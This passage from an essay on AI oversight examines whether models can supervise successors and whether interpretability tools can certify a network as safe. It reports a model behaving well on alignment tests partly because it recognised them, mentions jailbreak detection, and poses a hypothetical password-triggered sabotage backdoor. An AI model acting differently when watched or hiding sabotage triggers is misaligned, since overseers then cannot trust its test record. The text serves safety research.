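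They also disagreed about how far each new model will be ahead of the one that checks it. Hubinger argued that AI capabilities grow exponentially, so the gap will widen. The second reader answered that scores on combined benchmarks had risen at a steady rate, which suggests a constant gap. Neither measure directly shows how much harder it becomes to supervise the next model. Hubinger reported from his own work that Anthropic still relied extensively on people to catch alignment problems, so as of late 2025 models had not yet had to supervise their successors without human help.

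The good behaviour of current models is weaker evidence than it seems for a chain in which each model judges whether its successor is safe. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns, in a passage added a few days after publication, that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. The same caution applies to every model in the chain, because developers would have to rely on its test record when they let it judge its successor.

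## Does interpretability lack a way to show that an explanation is complete?

A test record covers only the situations somebody thought to test. Developers would depend on it less if they could see what a network computes internally. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out how those computations produce the network's behaviour. Its most ambitious supporters hope to understand a network thoroughly enough to certify that nothing dangerous is hidden in it.

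### The plan to list everything

Developers would like to claim, for example, that a model will never lie. Olah (2023) pointed out in *Interpretability Dreams* that machine learning doesn't normally support such claims, because it works with averages over a set of examples, while "never" includes situations outside any such set. He suggested checking the network's parts instead of every situation it might face. If researchers had a complete list of its features, meaning the separate concepts and patterns it represents, they could check them one by one. He called the idea vague and highly speculative, but thought it might be possible if researchers could overcome superposition and scale.

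In superposition, a network uses combinations of neurons to represent more concepts than it has neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives an example. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Someone who studies only neuron 1 finds that it responds to both cats and chairs, and can't say what it is for.

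In October 2023, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues separated such combinations in a very small language model in *Towards Monosemanticity*. Anthropic wrote in its announcement, *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, that the next main obstacle to interpreting large models seemed to be "engineering rather than science".

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The tool behind this optimism was the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that researchers train on the activity of a larger one. Suppose a layer has 512 neurons, so that its activity at any moment is a list x of 512 numbers. The SAE processes it in two steps:

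1. It converts x into a much longer list, with one number for each of about 4,000 possible features. Most of these numbers are zero.
2. Each feature has its own fixed pattern of 512 numbers. The SAE multiplies each pattern by the strength of its feature and adds up the results to rebuild x.

Leaving out a constant, this gives

x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + e

where f is the strength of a feature, d is its pattern, and e is whatever the SAE failed to rebuild. Training tries to make both e and the number of active features small. If only e mattered, the SAE could mix thousands of patterns for every word, and none of them would need to mean anything to a person. The limit on active features pushes it towards patterns that are useful on their own. People or language models then name each feature by looking at the text that activates it most.

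Anthropic found features for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text, among many others. A reviewer who didn't know which were features and which were neurons found the features much easier to interpret. Turning a feature up changed the model's output in predictable ways. The model had only one layer, so the obvious next step was to try bigger models.

### Losing to a simpler method

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check an SAE's features against. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore tested whether SAEs were useful. They reasoned that if SAEs would one day help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, they should already do something that simpler tools could not.

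The task was to recognise harmful requests, including ones with a jailbreak, which is text designed to get around a model's safeguards. Smith and colleagues trained on 4,046 requests and tested on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. They also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to count the words in an alarming sentence.

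The simpler method was a linear probe. It multiplies each number in the model's activity by a weight, adds the results, and flags the request if the total is high enough. Labelled examples determine the weights. The researchers expected the probe to pick up quirks of the training data and a few SAE features to work better on unfamiliar jailbreaks.

The opposite happened:

| Method | Familiar kinds of request | New requests and jailbreaks |
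|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| A single SAE feature | Failed to fit even the training examples | Worse than the linear probe |
| About 20 SAE features | Close to perfect | Clearly worse than the linear probe |

The score is the chance that a method rates a random harmful request above a random harmless one.

Another of their measurements bears more directly on completeness. They trained a linear probe on the SAE's rebuilt activity, which leaves out e. This lowered the score by only about 0.002 on familiar kinds of request, but by 0.048 on new ones. Further training of the SAE on chat data reduced the drop on new requests only to 0.039. The SAE had left out something that hardly mattered for familiar requests but mattered more for new ones, and a safety certificate is supposed to cover unfamiliar situations.

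Smith and colleagues couldn't tell whether the SAE had failed to find the right concept or whether "harmful intent" is a mixture of many concepts with no feature of its own. They did find one use for SAEs, which was exposing quirks in the training data. A feature that separated harmful from harmless requests well turned out to respond to question marks, because only the harmless training examples contained questions. The researchers removed such quirks before the main comparison. This also helped the linear probe, so the comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs.

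Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results on a wider range of tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they recalled that they were repeatedly misled at first by promising results, but the autoencoders' advantage disappeared once they looked hard for a good simple method to compare with. Most earlier successes came from detailed studies of single examples, with comparisons of uneven quality.

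SAEs had other problems that complicate a plan requiring one complete list of features. According to Astral Codex Ten, different teams that mapped the same model got different maps, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" could respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no apparent connection.

### Settling for partial understanding

Smith and colleagues cut back their work on SAEs. The DeepMind team announced a broader change in December 2025, when Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering. They now begin with a safety problem, find a measurable task that resembles it, and try the simplest methods first.

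Their main example comes from Anthropic. On Anthropic's existing alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time, partly because it had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers compared just two prompts to find a pattern of activity associated with being tested. When they subtracted that pattern from the model's activity, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better at this than the two-prompt comparison.

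Partial understanding was enough here because the researchers were looking for a problem and found one. That result holds even if the rest of the network is unexplained. If the rate had stayed at 0%, they would have had to ask what they might have missed, and certifying that a network is safe requires answering that question for the whole network.

Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, summarised Nanda's view as "the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead". The team was more careful in its own statement, writing that complete reverse-engineering might work with enough time and investment and recommending it as one bet among several.

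### Who still wants the whole picture

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the ambitious goal that month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compared shallow methods to fixing software by changing settings until it works again. Developers who don't know why a safety method works don't know when it will stop working, and future systems may be very different from current ones.

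He also pointed to progress. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words. Each head had 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500, and the explanation ignored another major type of component. Gao's team can now explain similarly complex behaviours with about half a dozen channels and neurons. To check a circuit, they replace the value of each component outside it with that component's average across the training data and see whether the behaviour persists.

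However, they do this in new models that they train to be easier to read, and randomly chosen neurons in these models are still much harder to understand than those in the selected circuits. Gao thinks the field could get to a fully interpretable GPT-1, a language model from 2018, and learn from it how to interpret larger ones. He accepts that full understanding may be impossible.

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire claimed that researchers, including himself, had misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, an idea he had helped to establish. A famous example is a neuron in an image model that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata noticed that both have a V shape. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also responds to foxes and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's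 face.

In his view, a neuron starts with one function and gains related ones. One neuron in a language model responded to "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In a preliminary study of the model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative direction in which a neuron can respond) have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Neurons in larger models seem to be more specialised and easier to recognise. He also expects each explained neuron to make its neighbours easier to explain, as in a crossword, so understanding the whole network may be easier than isolating a vague concept such as deception.

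In 2023 Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. He now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warns in *I Can See Everything* (2026) that the often-quoted jump from 1.7% to 90% does not compare like with like. Nanda, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, objected that Cammarata's definition of a single meaning was too loose. This is a serious worry because someone determined to find a common theme in a set of pictures often will. The technical paper that could help settle the matter had not yet been released when Cammarata published his essay.

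### Why 90% and 0.01% can both be right

Jacob Hilton of ARC responded that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026). This need not contradict Cammarata's 90%, because knowing what a neuron responds to is much less than knowing how the network uses that response. But the field has no agreed measure that a developer could use to decide which figure matters for safety.

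The missing step may therefore be a measure of how much of the computation an explanation leaves out. SAEs already provide a number, the size of the error e, but nobody knows how to interpret it. Nanda and colleagues report that this error "shows no signs of going away", and ask what it means for it to be lower but not zero. They add that larger SAEs find new concepts in what smaller ones left over, so the remainder isn't just noise. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* has a similar limitation, because it traces a calculation through a more readable replacement model that only approximates the original.

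Even a tiny average error might not be reassuring. Suppose an explanation covers what a network does on all but one of a million prompts, and that one contains a secret password that triggers sabotage. If all the prompts count equally, the explanation is 99.9999% complete, but it leaves out the sabotage.

A complete list of parts can also fail to show what the parts do together. In Hindustan Times, Nanda gives the example that the neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which make about 47 billion pairs, and a dangerous combination could involve many more than two neurons.

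Gao sees the measures as less of a problem. Researchers can replace a network's activity with what their explanations predict and check whether it still performs as well. He writes that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest tests of this kind, so the immediate task is to develop methods that pass. That seems a sensible way to guide research. But a test that checks performance only on ordinary data would miss the password too, and Gao agrees that none of the current tests is completely reliable. ARC's matching sampling principle is an attempt at a stricter test, though so far ARC has results only for untrained networks.

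### Has anyone shown that it can't be done?

Nobody has proved that a useful measure of completeness is impossible. The most direct argument that it is comes from a reader of *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, who pointed out that no person can hold all the detail in a large AI system. Answering one question at a time doesn't help much, because being sure of even one answer requires showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the system overturns it. The reader once hoped that good approximate arguments would be enough, but became less optimistic because of effects like self-repair. When researchers switch off one part of a network to see what it does, other parts may compensate and make the first look unimportant.

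This is a strong argument against full human understanding, but it doesn't rule out an explanation that only a computer can use, which is what ARC wants. Olah considered letting AI systems do the interpreting, but worried about whether people could trust the auditing system. Cryptographic scrambling is a more formal reason for doubt, but nobody has shown that ordinary training scrambles a network's weights in a similar way.

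A complete explanation may also be unnecessary. Nanda and colleagues think that networks have some clear structure that drives most of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb. They would be content to ignore the tail or put a limit on its effects. A proven limit could support a certificate even if nobody understood the tail, but they don't offer a way to calculate that limit.

### A change of plan without a counterexample

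Christiano gave up on the simple version of imitative generalization because of a thought experiment alone, one about atoms. The DeepMind team changed course after sparse autoencoders (SAEs) performed worse on real models than methods that use less compute, and didn't need a hypothetical case in which every possible version would fail.

Such evidence is harder to dismiss as exotic, but it is less helpful for repairing the plan. The atom story showed what a better method would have to handle, whereas a lost comparison shows only that one tool did one job badly. Smith and colleagues also admit that they find it extremely hard to tell fundamental faults from fixable ones. Other researchers could therefore reasonably continue the work. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) includes new work on predicting which features will change a model's behaviour.

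Interpretability partly matches the three signs of reclassification. Anthropic's remark about engineering is a clearer example of the first sign than anything in the older cases, and the DeepMind team did change its work, but mostly because one family of tools performed poorly. The lack of a completeness measure is a separate, more general problem that would remain even if a better SAE beat every linear probe. For now, it blocks the plan to certify a network, but researchers can still search for particular faults as ordinary engineering.

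The DeepMind researchers think they could have learned about the weakness of SAEs sooner. They spent much of 2024 reducing the reconstruction error and the number of active features. They later felt they had learned little in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* about whether SAEs could make a model's activity readable. They learned far more once they tried to use SAEs for a task.
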